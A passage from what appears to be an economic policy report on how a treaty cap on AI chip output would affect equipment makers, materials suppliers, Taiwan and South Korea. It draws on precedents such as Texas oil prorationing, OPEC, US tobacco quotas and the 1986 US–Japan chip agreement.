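The categories do show where growth comes from. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes ASML's 2025 sales of logic equipment to expansion at leading-edge foundries, supported by AI demand, and its memory sales to investment in HBM and DDR5, the standard memory for servers and computers. Memory makers accounted for 56 percent of ASML's orders in the last quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026) reported that Applied Materials' orders for DRAM, leading-edge logic and advanced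 packaging sped up in the summer of 2026. Foundries bought roughly three-fifths of Lam's new machines in late 2025, and memory makers bought about a third.

AI chips can be a small share of chip production and still account for most equipment sales. Suppose that of 100 machines, 20 make AI chips and 80 make other chips. Each year, AI capacity doubles, other capacity grows by 5 percent, and a tenth of all machines need replacing. Chipmakers then buy 22 machines for AI chips and 12 for other chips. If a cap freezes AI output, they buy only 2 for AI chips, and total sales fall from 34 machines to 14, a drop of 59 percent.

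### What would soften the loss

Chipmakers would keep expanding production of uncapped chips, perhaps faster than before. Phone and computer makers are short of memory, so memory makers would still have reason to add capacity for them. But if the cap cut AI chip output below its current level, AI chip factories left idle could supply some of those customers without new machines.

Moving to newer manufacturing processes would help equipment makers less. TSMC's advanced processes share most of their tools. If chipmakers converted a fifth of the 100 machines in the first example to a newer process each year, they would need only 2 or 3 new ones, raising annual sales from 10 machines to about 13. The MIRI draft's limits on chip research would also give chipmakers less reason to convert. A cap on the number of chips would hurt equipment makers less than a cap on computing power, because designers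 would want larger chips, which take more wafers and more machines to make.

Service income is also less secure than the table suggests. ASML's figure combines repairs with upgrades, and many upgrades help a machine process more wafers per hour. A factory that isn't allowed to increase its output has little reason to buy those. ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, said that upgrades had grown surprisingly strongly in the third quarter of 2026, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). Some of ASML's recent service growth therefore came from the rush to expand output, which a cap would stop. Repair income should hold up as long as the machines keep running.

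Existing orders might delay the fall. ASML (2026) reported a backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, equal to about 19 months of machine sales at that year's rate. Memory makers accounted for 40 percent of the backlog, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. But customers who could not use the machines would try to cancel or postpone delivery. The MIRI draft's limits on transfers of chipmaking machinery could also stop ASML from delivering machines that customers still wanted.

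Equipment makers are spending money to expand. In July 2026, ASML planned to raise its annual capacity for standard extreme ultraviolet lithography from about 65 machines in 2026 to about 85 in 2027, and was considering a further 30 percent increase in 2028, to about 110. By October, customers wanted more machines than ASML planned to make in 2027 or 2028, and some were interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030. If a cap arrived after that expansion, ASML would have paid for factories it did not need. Its suppliers, such as the lens maker Zeiss, would face the same problem.

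Equipment makers could not easily make up for lost sales with higher prices. They can raise prices now because chipmakers are competing for scarce machines, and a cap on chips would end that scarcity. Applied Materials' operating margin on equipment rose from 33.2 percent to 38.0 percent in a year, which 24/7 Wall St. attributed partly to tight supply.

### What past losses looked like

The memory glut of 2022 and 2023 shows how quickly equipment sales can fall. SK hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Quarterly revenue at Lam, which depended heavily on memory makers, fell 39 percent, from about $5.3 billion at the end of 2022 to about $3.2 billion two quarters later. New American export controls on China also contributed to the drop. Lam's income from service, parts and upgrades fell far less than its sales of new machines. The company cut about 1,300 jobs, or 7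 percent of its workforce.

World sales of chipmaking equipment fell by only about 1 percent in 2023, because Chinese companies bought almost 30 percent more than the year before, much of it for older kinds of chips. Other customers can therefore make up for lost equipment sales when one part of the market collapses. It is unclear whether they could do so again if a cap stopped growth in AI chips.

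Export controls have so far cost these companies less than they feared. After the United States tightened its rules in October 2022, Applied Materials expected to lose up to $2.5 billion of sales in its next fiscal year, about a tenth of its revenue, and Lam expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion. But sales to China grew because Chinese factories bought so many of the machines that the rules still allowed. A US House committee found in 2025 that the five companies had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022 and about 39 percent of their combined sales.

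More recently, AI demand has made up for weaker sales to China, and a cap on AI chips would reduce that demand. In October 2025, ASML (2025) expected its Chinese sales to "decline significantly" in 2026, but did not expect total sales to fall. A year later it forecast total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, over a third more than in 2025. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue fell from 35 percent to 28 percent in the year to the summer of 2026. Total revenue grew by about a quarter, so sales to China stayed at about $2.6 billion a quarter and all the growth came from elsewhere.

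### How equipment makers lobbied against export controls

Equipment makers fought the export controls, though their losses turned out to be manageable. Peter Wennink, who ran ASML until April 2024, later said he had lobbied where possible to keep the restrictions from becoming too tight. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA told American officials in 2024 that the rules were hurting American companies without stopping China's progress.

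The American companies objected especially to rules that left foreign competitors free to take their customers. SEMI, the industry's trade association, also argued against controls that one country imposes alone. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own restrictions in 2023, but these still differed from the American rules. When the United States tightened its rules again in December 2024, it exempted equipment shipped from those two countries from some of the new restrictions.

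A worldwide cap would answer suppliers' complaint about losing sales to foreign rivals, because the rivals would be capped too. But it would threaten much more of suppliers' business than export controls did, so they would have more reason to oppose it. Gary Dickerson, the chief executive of Applied Materials, told analysts in November 2026 that AI can grow only as fast as the chip industry expands. That is a reason to buy his company's machines, but it also supports a cap, since limiting chip output would then limit AI's growth.

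### Materials follow output

Chipmakers use up silicon wafers, gases and photoresists (light-sensitive coatings used in lithography) as they make chips. If output stays at 100, materials sales would stay at their level when the freeze began. If output would otherwise have grown by 30 percent a year, those sales would be 23 percent below their uncapped level after one year and 54 percent after three. A cap that cut output by 20 percent would cut materials sales by about 20 percent.

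In 2023, world sales of chipmaking materials fell by about 8 percent, far less than Lam's revenue did. The decline can last longer, though, when customers have stocks to use up. Shipments of silicon wafers fell by about 14 percent that year and a further 3 percent in 2024, partly because chipmakers were using up wafers they had stored, even though chip sales were already recovering in 2024.

Gas suppliers such as Linde and Air Liquide have more protection because they often build plants beside a chip factory under long contracts that require minimum payments. Makers of wafers and photoresists are more exposed if they have just built plants for growth that a cap would prevent.

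### Could chipmakers compensate them?

If a cap made chipmakers richer, they could easily afford to compensate equipment makers. If ASML and Applied Materials each lost 75 percent of their machine sales, their combined gross profit would fall by about $7 billion a quarter, at their latest gross margins and $1.15 to the euro. Nvidia and SK hynix together made about $140 billion of operating profit in their latest quarters, so a 5 percent increase would cover the loss.

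Chipmakers would also save the full price of every machine they did not buy, while equipment makers would lose only their profit on it, roughly half the price. The saving would not necessarily make chipmakers better off, because each machine might have earned them far more than it cost. If chipmakers were worse off with the cap than without it, they would have no gain to share.

Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The test does not require the winners to pay, and nothing in the MIRI draft or in Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal would make chipmakers compensate their suppliers. Chipmakers owe suppliers nothing for machines they never ordered. The gain might also be spread among Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers, so each would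 prefer to let the others pay.

National taxes would not solve the problem, because the winners and losers are in different countries. The Netherlands could not tax SK hynix's profits in South Korea to compensate ASML. Governments could auction permits and agree to share the proceeds across borders, or give equipment makers some permits to sell, much as Alaska's crab plan gave shares to processors. Either would require chipmakers or their governments to give up money they would otherwise keep.

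ASML has the best chance of collecting some of the chipmakers' higher profits without such an agreement. Chipmakers cannot keep its most advanced machines running for long without its parts and engineers, so it could charge more for service when their profits rose. Existing contracts and competition law would limit the increase. Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron compete with one another for many of their sales, and a freeze would leave them competing for far fewer orders.

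## What would Taiwan and South Korea gain or lose?

South Korea could gain from a cap that kept memory scarce if Korean companies or their government held the permits. Taiwan has less to gain, because TSMC charges less than it could and foreign investors own most of the company. Both countries would lose the income that building new factories brings, and the United States would probably want a share of any gain.

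### How a country can gain by selling less

A country's terms of trade are the ratio of its export prices to its import prices. When the ratio rises, the same exports pay for more imports. A country that supplies much of the world's chips can raise their price by selling fewer, and foreign buyers pay most of the increase. John Stuart Mill similarly argued in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that a tax on exports can fall partly on foreigners.

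In the invented market, the price is 100 minus the number sold, and each chip costs 20 to make. Suppose many competing companies in one country make all the chips and export them. They sell 80 at 20 each and earn nothing above cost. If their government limits exports to 40, the price rises to 60 and the country earns 1,600 above cost from foreign buyers. An export tax of 40 per chip would have the same effect, but the government would collect the money. The best tax for the country, as a share of the price foreigners pay, equals 1 divided by the elasticity of their demand (Lerner's condition).

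A country gains nothing this way if its exporters already restrict output as a monopolist would. It can also lose if another country's producers respond by selling more. Suppose two Korean memory makers and an American one each sell 20 units in the same market, and the Korean companies together make a profit of 800. If South Korea alone cuts its companies' sales from 40 to 30, the American company expands to 25, and Korean profit falls to 750. If the American company couldn't expand because its factories were already full, Korean profit would rise to 900. A worldwide cap of 40, divided equally among the three companies, would raise Korean profit to 1,067.

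South Korea therefore has more reason to want a worldwide cap than to restrict its own exports. Trade law is another reason to prefer a worldwide cap, because World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit export quotas, though not export taxes. Governments would probably have to justify a cap under the national security exception.

### How much would stay at home

Higher profits help a country only to the extent that its own people or government receive them. In 2025, foreign investors owned roughly 73 percent of TSMC, about half of Samsung Electronics and a little over half of SK hynix.

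Suppose a cap adds $100 to a Korean memory maker's profit. If tax takes a quarter and foreigners own half the company, South Korea would keep about $62. TSMC pays only about 17 percent of its profit in income tax, and Taiwan would keep about $39 of an extra $100. Taiwan also taxes dividends paid to foreigners, usually at 21 percent, which would raise its share to about $52 if TSMC paid out all the after-tax profit.

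Either government could keep more of the extra profit by selling permits or taxing exports, because that money would never reach shareholders. But if the treaty gave the permits to chip designers, most of the extra profit would go to Nvidia in the United States.

### Two different booms

| | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2025 | 8.76% | about 1% |
| Forecast growth, 2026 | 13.28% | 3.9% |
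| Forecast growth, 2027 | 6.51% | 4.1% |
| Chips' share of exports, 2025 | about a third | about a quarter |

The Taiwanese forecasts are the government's, as reported in News.at's *Taiwans Wirtschaft wächst durch KI-Boom um über 13 Prozent* (2026) and Cedar News' *Taiwan raises 2026 GDP growth projection to 13.28% on strong AI demand* (2026). The Korean forecasts are the central bank's, as reported in 이 (2026), *신현송 "올해 명목 GDP 3000조 넘을 것"⋯반도체 영업이익 700조 육박*.

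Both countries have since become more dependent on AI. Chips made up 51.8 percent of South Korea's exports in November 2026, according to *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026). The growth rates in that report imply a share of about 28 percent a year earlier. In Taiwan, two technology categories made up 83 percent of October's exports, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record...* (2026). Those categories include servers, which contain many imported parts, so the 83 percent figure overstates what Taiwan earns from chips.

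South Korea's boom owes much more to prices. Its output was 3.4 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to KDI (2026), a government-funded research institute. But real gross domestic income, which measures what the country's income can buy, rose 18.8 percent, mainly because memory became much more expensive (Xinhua, *S. Korea's real GDP grows 1.0 pct on quarter in Q3*, 2026). Taiwan's growth figures measure extra output, which a cap would limit directly.

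Growing demand let South Korea sell more at these higher prices, whereas a cap would end the growth in volume. Xinhua's *S. Korea's export volume surges at record pace in October* (2026) reported that export volume rose 43.9 percent in a year while export value rose 107.6 percent, which implies that export prices rose by about 44 percent. Import prices rose more slowly, so the terms of trade improved by 21.3 percent.

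### Tax revenue

Taxes on chip profits arrive late and vary a lot. South Korea collected 103.6 trillion won in corporate tax in 2022 and 62.5 trillion in 2024, after the memory glut. The government expects 101.3 trillion won in 2026 and 216.7 trillion in 2027, mostly because of Samsung and SK hynix (Park 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*).

Samsung paid 3.99 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of 2026 and SK hynix paid 7.22 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). The total of 11.2 trillion won was less than 5 percent of their operating profit for the period, because Korean companies pay most of the tax on a year's profit in the following year. TSMC's tax rate implies that it owed roughly $10 billion on its 2025 profit.

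A cap that prevented gluts could make a government's revenue from chips steadier, but that revenue would then depend on the treaty. If the treaty collapsed, producers could expand again and prices might fall quickly, leaving the government with spending plans that assumed high chip prices.

### South Korea's argument over the windfall

South Koreans are already debating who should benefit from high memory chip prices. The Bank of Korea estimates that non-financial companies will produce 576 trillion won more value added in 2026 than their ten-year trend predicts. The table shows where the bank expects the money to go, according to fnnews' *한은 "반도체 초과 부가가치 576조..기업이 57%, 가계 몫은 7%"* (2026).

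| Recipient | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 328 trillion won | 57% |
| Government | 177 trillion won | 31% |
| Households | 41 trillion won | 7% |
| Financial institutions and abroad | 30 trillion won | 5% |

The table understates foreigners' gains because they also own part of the companies. If they hold half the shares of the companies that keep the 328 trillion won, about 164 trillion won ultimately belongs to them.

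One of several official plans for the government's part is the finance ministry's proposed Future Fund, which would save unexpected revenue in good years and spend it in bad ones. Jun (2026), in *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*, said the fund could reach 212.3 trillion won. Lee Tae-suk of KDI said such a fund could protect long-term investment but warned that it could also give policymakers too much freedom over the money.

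In late November, Kim Min-seok, the leader of the ruling Democratic Party, suggested considering a citizens' dividend, or "K-bonus," from the extra tax revenue. ETNews reported the objection that, because the revenue may be temporary, the government should use it to invest in future industries and strengthen public finances.

Other proposals concern the companies' own profits. *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* (Jung, 2026) reported that President Lee Jae Myung and other senior officials wanted a national or even international debate about excess corporate gains, partly to narrow the pay gap between large and small companies. Supporters of sharing argue that subcontractors helped earn the profits and that taxpayers paid for some of the infrastructure. There is no agreed definition of "excess" (Jung, 2026, *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them*).

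Employees and shareholders have already received some of the money. The Bank of Korea found that bonuses at Samsung and SK hynix raised consumer spending in chipmaking areas such as Icheon by up to 4 percent compared with other areas, according to mt.co.kr (2026). The bank expects bonuses to be about five times as large in 2027 but to add at most 0.09 percentage points to national growth. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, including at least 30 trillion in dividends and more than 60 trillion in share buybacks, as Nam reported. Roughly half of the total would benefit foreigners.

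A cap would probably strengthen demands for a share of the companies' profits. Samsung and SK hynix can now say that they earned their profits by making products customers want. They would find it harder to say this about any extra profit that existed only because the law limited output.

### What the countries would give up

Many households have yet to benefit from the boom. In South Korea, real household income fell in the third quarter, and the central bank raised its interest rate to 3.25 percent, partly because chip exports had made growth stronger than expected (Park, *Soaring borrowing costs deepen gap between Korea's chip-led growth, household finances*, 2026). In Taiwan, the gains are concentrated among companies that supply the AI industry (EconoTimes, *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand*, 2026).

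A cap could widen that gap. Only about a tenth of South Korea's 576 trillion won goes to wages at first, and higher prices on the same number of chips would create few new jobs. Construction employs people more directly. Samsung Group and SK Group have promised to invest 4,755 trillion won, about $3 trillion, in chips and AI infrastructure (Nam 2026, *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits’ despite investment pledge*). A cap would remove the reason for some of those projects, though the companies would still need factories for uncapped chips.

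The Bank of Korea expects companies to save 266 trillion of their 328 trillion won this year, and thinks much of the savings will later go into new factories and equipment. If a cap blocked the most profitable projects, companies would have more reason to pay the money out to shareholders, half of whom are foreign.

Information technology accounts for 46 percent of manufacturers' equipment investment in South Korea (홍 2026, *역대급 반도체 호황이 만든 576조원⋯기업 '쏠림'·가계 '찔끔'*). If a cap halved that spending, manufacturers' total equipment investment would fall by 23 percent. National income would fall by less than the lost investment, because chipmakers import many of their machines. Builders and local suppliers would bear most of the remaining loss.

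Exporters that make no AI chips would lose sales too. South Korea's computer exports, which include storage drives for data centers, were five times as large in November 2026 as a year earlier. KDI also linked strong exports of electronics, steel and other metals to data center construction. With fewer accelerators to install, AI companies would build fewer data centers and buy less of everything that goes into them. Taiwan's server makers would lose sales for the same reason.

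South Korea could lose a lot if a cap lowered chip profits, because its chip industry is so large. The Bank of Korea's governor, Shin Hyun-song, estimated that chip companies' operating profit would approach 700 trillion won in 2026, more than a fifth of national income. If a cap reduced that profit by 20 percent, the country would lose more than 4 percent of its annual output. Finance Minister Lee Hyoung-il has warned that the industry's growing share of the economy leaves the country more exposed to shocks from abroad.

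### Taiwan's silicon shield

For Taiwan, security may matter more than profit. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. According to the "silicon shield" theory, Taiwan's chip industry helps deter an attack, because an attack would deprive China of chips its economy needs and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. The journalist Craig Addison popularized the term in his book *Silicon Shield* (2001), and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021.

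The economic side of the theory is plausible. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of its annual output, partly because of lost chips. It is much less clear that such costs would determine what China's leaders do, since they regard Taiwan as a question of sovereignty. American export controls have also cut Chinese companies off from many of the best chips made in Taiwan, so China has less to lose than it once did.

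A cap might strengthen the shield by making Taiwan harder to replace. The MIRI draft's limits on transfers of chipmaking machinery would make it hard for other countries to build factories like TSMC's. With little spare capacity elsewhere, the loss of Taiwan's output would be difficult to make up.

But a cap would also show that the major powers could accept a smaller supply of AI chips. Chips already in data centers would keep working for years after an attack, so AI companies would not lose all their computing power at once. If the United States and China led the treaty, as in the MIRI draft, Taiwan might have little say over its quota. China opposes treating Taiwan as a state, so even Taiwan's right to sign could be disputed.

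Seizing the factories would probably not give China a working chip industry. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make them inoperable because they rely on constant contact with foreign suppliers. A cap would make the factories more valuable to anyone who could operate them, but keeping them running would still be very difficult without ASML's engineers and parts.

Pressure to move production is a more immediate concern. In September 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half the chips America needs, but Taiwan's vice premier rejected the idea. TSMC had already promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. In July 2026, Lutnick called on Samsung and SK hynix to build memory factories in the United States too, although neither had plans to make advanced memory chips there, according to Lee (2026),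 in *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'*.

Under a cap, every chip made in a new American factory would replace one made elsewhere. Suppose Taiwan makes 90 chips and the United States makes 10. If the United States adds capacity for 20 more without a cap, Taiwan can still make 90. If a cap holds the total at 100 and the new factories receive permits for 20, Taiwan can make only 70. Taiwan would therefore have a large stake in whether permits belonged to chip companies, which could use them abroad, or to the countries where the chips are made.

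### The United States as a rival claimant

The US government has already arranged to take part of the profit from chips made in Taiwan. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licenses. The arrangement probably raised little money, because China discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent.

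If a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, the government's quarter of revenue is a third of Nvidia's gross profit, unless Nvidia can raise its price. The government can ask for this share because Nvidia needs its permission to export.

The legality of the 15 percent deal is disputed. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee for considering a license application. The government could reply that the companies agreed voluntarily, but they could not sell the chips without a license. In January 2026, the Trump administration structured the later arrangement as a 25 percent import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The Constitution allows import duties, so the tariff is easier to defend, though opponents can argue that it is in effect an export tax.

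American officials may also want some of South Korea's memory profits. Lee cites an industry source who said that Rick Switzer, the deputy US trade representative, told South Korea's trade minister in June 2026 that the United States deserved a share. He reportedly argued that American companies had contributed to the profits by buying so many Korean chips. A senior Korean official confirmed that the US side had made such a claim, but the trade ministry said it was unaware of it, and the US government did not respond to questions.

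By that reasoning, the claim would grow if a cap raised memory prices, because American customers would pay much of the increase. The United States could press the claim through tariffs, or by demanding more permits for factories on its own soil before agreeing to a treaty. South Korea and Taiwan would have leverage too, since a cap could hardly work without the countries that make most of the world's advanced memory and processors.

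## What happened to producers under earlier government-backed limits?

Government-backed limits have often raised prices, but producers have rarely kept the whole gain for long. Texas oil companies spent much of theirs on unnecessary wells, while American tobacco growers ended up paying theirs to quota owners. Japanese memory makers, the closest precedent for an AI chip cap, earned a windfall in the late 1980s but soon lost a large part of their market to South Korean producers.

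### How producers lose the gain

When a limit creates scarcity rent, companies spend money to get or keep it. Economists call the resulting loss rent dissipation. Gordon Tullock described it in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), where he compared monopoly to theft. Theft itself only moves money, but society loses the time thieves spend stealing and the resources owners spend on locks. Earlier economists had mostly counted only the sales a monopoly prevented as a loss to society, because the higher price only moved money from buyers to sellers.

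In the invented market, the price is 100 minus the number of chips sold and each chip costs 20 to make, so many competing companies would sell 80 chips at cost. A cap of 40 creates a rent of 1,600 and prevents the sale of chips that buyers value at 800 more than they cost to make. If companies spend 1,600 on winning permits, society loses 2,400 and the companies are no richer than before.

Anne Krueger named this kind of spending "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). She studied import licenses, which some governments gave out in proportion to factory capacity, so companies built factories they did not need. Krueger estimated that the rents companies competed for were worth about 7 percent of India's national income in 1964 and, for import licenses alone, about 15 percent of Turkey's in 1968.

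Richard Posner's *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1975) explains why companies might spend the whole rent competing for it. In the extreme case, ten companies with an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth $1 million will each spend up to $100,000 to get it. But if quotas depend only on sales from before anyone proposed the limit, for example, the first holders keep the rent.

Later permit holders may still gain nothing from the limit. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, asked why people in industries that receive government help often do no better than anyone else. Suppose a permit earns 40 a year and investors want a return of 10 percent. The first holder gets the permit free and can sell it for 400. The buyer who pays 400 earns only the normal 10 percent return. But if the government abolishes the permits, the buyer loses 400, so people who never received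 a windfall have good reason to defend the limit.

### Texas oil and unnecessary wells

The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, limited output through "prorationing." It estimated demand each month and told well owners what share of their wells' capacity they could use. The owners paid nothing for these quotas.

The commission began by limiting output from individual fields. Its first order, in 1928, held the Hendrick field to 150,000 barrels a day, or 20 percent of its capacity, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. For the nearby Yates field, it based one-fourth of each tract's quota on the tract's area and three-fourths on how much its wells could produce.

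In the early 1930s, a flood of oil from the new East Texas field drove down prices worldwide. A court ruled that the commission could prevent physical waste but not restrict output to support prices. The legislature changed the law in 1932, but some producers sold "hot oil" in excess of their quotas and others won injunctions against the commission's orders. The limits became much easier to enforce in 1935, when a federal law blocked shipments of oil that exceeded state quotas.

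According to the state archive, prorationing kept prices considerably higher than they would have been in a free market. High prices attracted foreign oil, so the federal government restricted imports from 1959 and gave refiners tradable import tickets. World Oil's *Railroad Commission can help to solve overproduction in tandem with other entities* explains that a ticket was worth the difference between American and Middle Eastern crude prices. In the late 1960s that was about $1.25 a barrel, while American crude sold for a little over $3. The price difference measures the combined effect of state quotas and import limits, and refiners collected it on imported oil.

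Oil producers wasted much of their own gain. A company could often get a larger quota by drilling an unnecessary well into the same oil, which is an example of Krueger's mechanism. Texas also exempted wells with very low output, so the commission had to restrict the best wells most. By 1962 many of them could run for only about eight days a month. The economist Morris Adelman estimated in 1964 that this system wasted around $2 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the value of American crude output.

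Texas has not used prorationing since 1973. Austin Monitor's *Amid historic oil bust, Texas regulators consider the once unthinkable* (2020) reported that some oil companies asked for its return when prices collapsed in 2020. The commission declined their request. Its chairman had objected that Texas "does not operate in a vacuum," according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Is Depression-Era Production Regulation What OPEC Really Wants To See?*

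### OPEC and cheating

OPEC's founders modeled it on the Texas commission in 1960, but it did not assign formal quotas until 1982. Its members are governments, and no court can fine them for producing too much.

Most members have cheated on their quotas. From 1982 to 2009, the group exceeded its quotas 96 percent of the time, and its nine main members exceeded theirs by an average of 10 percent. Changes in quotas explain less than 2 percent of the monthly changes in those members' output.

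Small members have the most to gain from cheating. Suppose ten equal producers share a cap of 40 chips in the invented market. Each sells 4 chips at 60 and makes a profit of 160. If one secretly doubles its output to 8, the price falls only to 56, so its profit rises by 80 percent to 288. Each of the other producers makes 10 percent less profit.

A large member can punish cheats by flooding the market, but it takes heavy losses itself. Saudi Arabia cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to below 4 million in 1985 while other members exceeded their quotas. It then stopped holding back and increased production, and within months the price of oil had fallen by more than half. Griffin and Xiong, in *The Incentive to Cheat*, calculate that punishment is still the best strategy for the Saudis. They also find that members have less reason to cheat because oil is finite. A country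 that leaves a barrel in the ground can sell it later, whereas a chipmaker that leaves a factory idle for a month loses that month's output for good.

Economists disagree about whether OPEC restricts output at all. Its members deplete their reserves more slowly than other countries do, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for factors such as investment risk and the size of each country's reserves per person. However, *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) estimates that OPEC's market power prevented more than 67 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions between 1970 and 2021. If nearly all of that came from burning less oil, output was lower by roughly 7 or 8 million barrels a day.

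Both findings could be right if Saudi Arabia and a few others hold back oil for their own benefit and would do so even without quotas. Traders do pay attention to OPEC. Nazer and Pescatori (2022), in *OPEC and the Oil Market*, found that oil prices move more than usual around its meetings.

Members also lose money on capacity they cannot use. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) expanded its capacity, argued for a higher quota in 2021, and left OPEC on May 1, 2026, after 59 years. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) reported that the UAE pumped 470,000 barrels a day more in September than its old quota would have allowed. The state oil company disputes the data. Analysts disagree about the cause of the increase because the war with Iran had disrupted supplies, and one mainly credited the UAE's willingness to take risks to restart exports. According to Times of Oman's *Opec's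 global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026), the departure could leave OPEC with less than a third of the world's crude production.

### Tobacco and the owners of quotas

From the 1930s until 2004, the US government supported tobacco prices and limited how much growers could sell. It attached the quotas to farms and gave them to the first owners for free. By the end, most growers leased part of their quota from other people, some of whom did not farm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*.

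The program raised prices. Economists who simulated its removal expected American tobacco to become 20 to 23 percent cheaper, assuming that growers could easily produce more. But foreign growers had no quotas. The USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. Tobacco Industry Responding to New Competitors, New Challenges* found that burley, a type of cigarette tobacco, cost $1.40 a pound more in the United States than in Malawi in 2000, up from 25 cents in earlier decades. The program's formula raised the support price nearly every year. Buyers turned to imports, and the government cut quotas in response to weaker demand.

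The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center describes what this did to an average burley grower in Tennessee.

| | 1997 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | 10,000 pounds | 4,200 pounds |
| Market price per pound | above $1.80 | near $2.00 |
| Cost of quota per pound | 8 to 10 cents | 60 cents or more |
| Grower's profit for the year | $8,000 to $9,000 | a few hundred dollars to $1,000 |

More than half of the fall in profit came from the smaller quota. At the 1997 profit of about 85 cents a pound, 4,200 pounds would still have earned roughly $3,600. About $2,100 of that went to the higher cost of quota, which growers who leased paid to quota owners. Tobacco is therefore a good example of Tullock's trap, but growers were also in trouble simply because they sold much less tobacco.

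To end the program, Congress had to compensate quota owners and growers. Under the 2004 buyout, quota owners received $7 a pound and active growers $3. At a lease rate of 60 cents a pound, $7 equaled nearly 12 years of lease payments. Tobacco manufacturers and importers funded the buyout, which totaled about $9.6 billion over ten years. Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra (2009) found in *The Post-Buyout Experience* that many farms then stopped growing tobacco and that those that remained were mostly larger.

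### Japanese cars and better models

In 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. It raised the limit to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985, and ended it in 1994. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) divided the total among carmakers according to past exports, which favored Toyota and Nissan over smaller rivals.

Estimates of the price effect vary widely. *The cost of the voluntary export restraint of Japanese automobile exports*, a thesis, estimates that the limit added $95 to the price of a car in 1981 and $241 in 1984. Robert Crandall of the Brookings Institution put the increase in 1983 at about $1,000 for Japanese cars and $400 for American ones. In *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (1999), Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes found that the limit had little effect on prices in the first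 years and a much larger effect later in the decade.

Much of the money went to Japan. The thesis estimates that from 1981 to 1984 the limit cost American buyers $8.9 billion, while American carmakers gained only $403 million. Some of the difference was pure loss from cars that people did not buy, and some went to American dealers, who charged more than the list price for scarce models. Robert Feenstra's *How Costly Is Protectionism?* (1992) reports estimates that Japan gained between $2.2 billion and $7.9 billion a year in the mid-1980s. If the United States had used a tariff instead, its government would have collected some of the money that went to Japanese carmakers.

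Japanese companies used their limited quotas to sell more expensive cars. Feenstra attributed about two-thirds of the first-year rise in import prices to better quality, so a $900 increase would have included about $600 of improvements. Part of the apparent windfall therefore paid for larger engines and extra equipment.

Japanese carmakers also built factories in the United States, where the limit did not apply. Honda began making cars in Ohio in 1982 and Nissan in Tennessee in 1983. American Compass' *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit* credits the limit with creating a car industry in the American South. But the think tank favors such policies, and a weaker dollar after 1985 also made American factories more attractive. As these factories grew, Japanese exports fell below the limit, so it no longer restricted them.

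### The 1986 chip agreement

Japan's share of the DRAM market rose from under 30 percent in 1978 to about 75 percent in 1986. When computer sales slowed in 1985, the memory market shrank by 60 percent. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) describes how Micron, then a tiny company, accused Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices. By 1986 the US government was about to impose heavy duties.

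Japan avoided the duties by agreeing to stop the dumping. Every quarter, the US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company's exports to the United States, based on that company's production costs. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, points out that Japanese producers preferred an export limit to duties because they would collect the scarcity rent themselves.

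The agreement set minimum prices but no limit on output. MITI had to turn the minimum prices into output limits, which it did by asking companies to make less. It published forecasts that served as production targets, and in February 1987 it recommended a 10 percent cut. Clyde Prestowitz, a former American trade negotiator, later wrote that the United States had in effect asked Japan for "a government-led cartel."

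At first the cartel worked badly. MITI could delay companies' export licenses but had no legal power to make them cut production. Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was reportedly one of the least cooperative, even though its parent company benefited from the agreement. Chips also remained cheaper in the rest of Asia than in the United States, so traders bought them there and smuggled them in through Canada or Mexico. A car trunk could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 per chip was worth up to $50,000 a trip.

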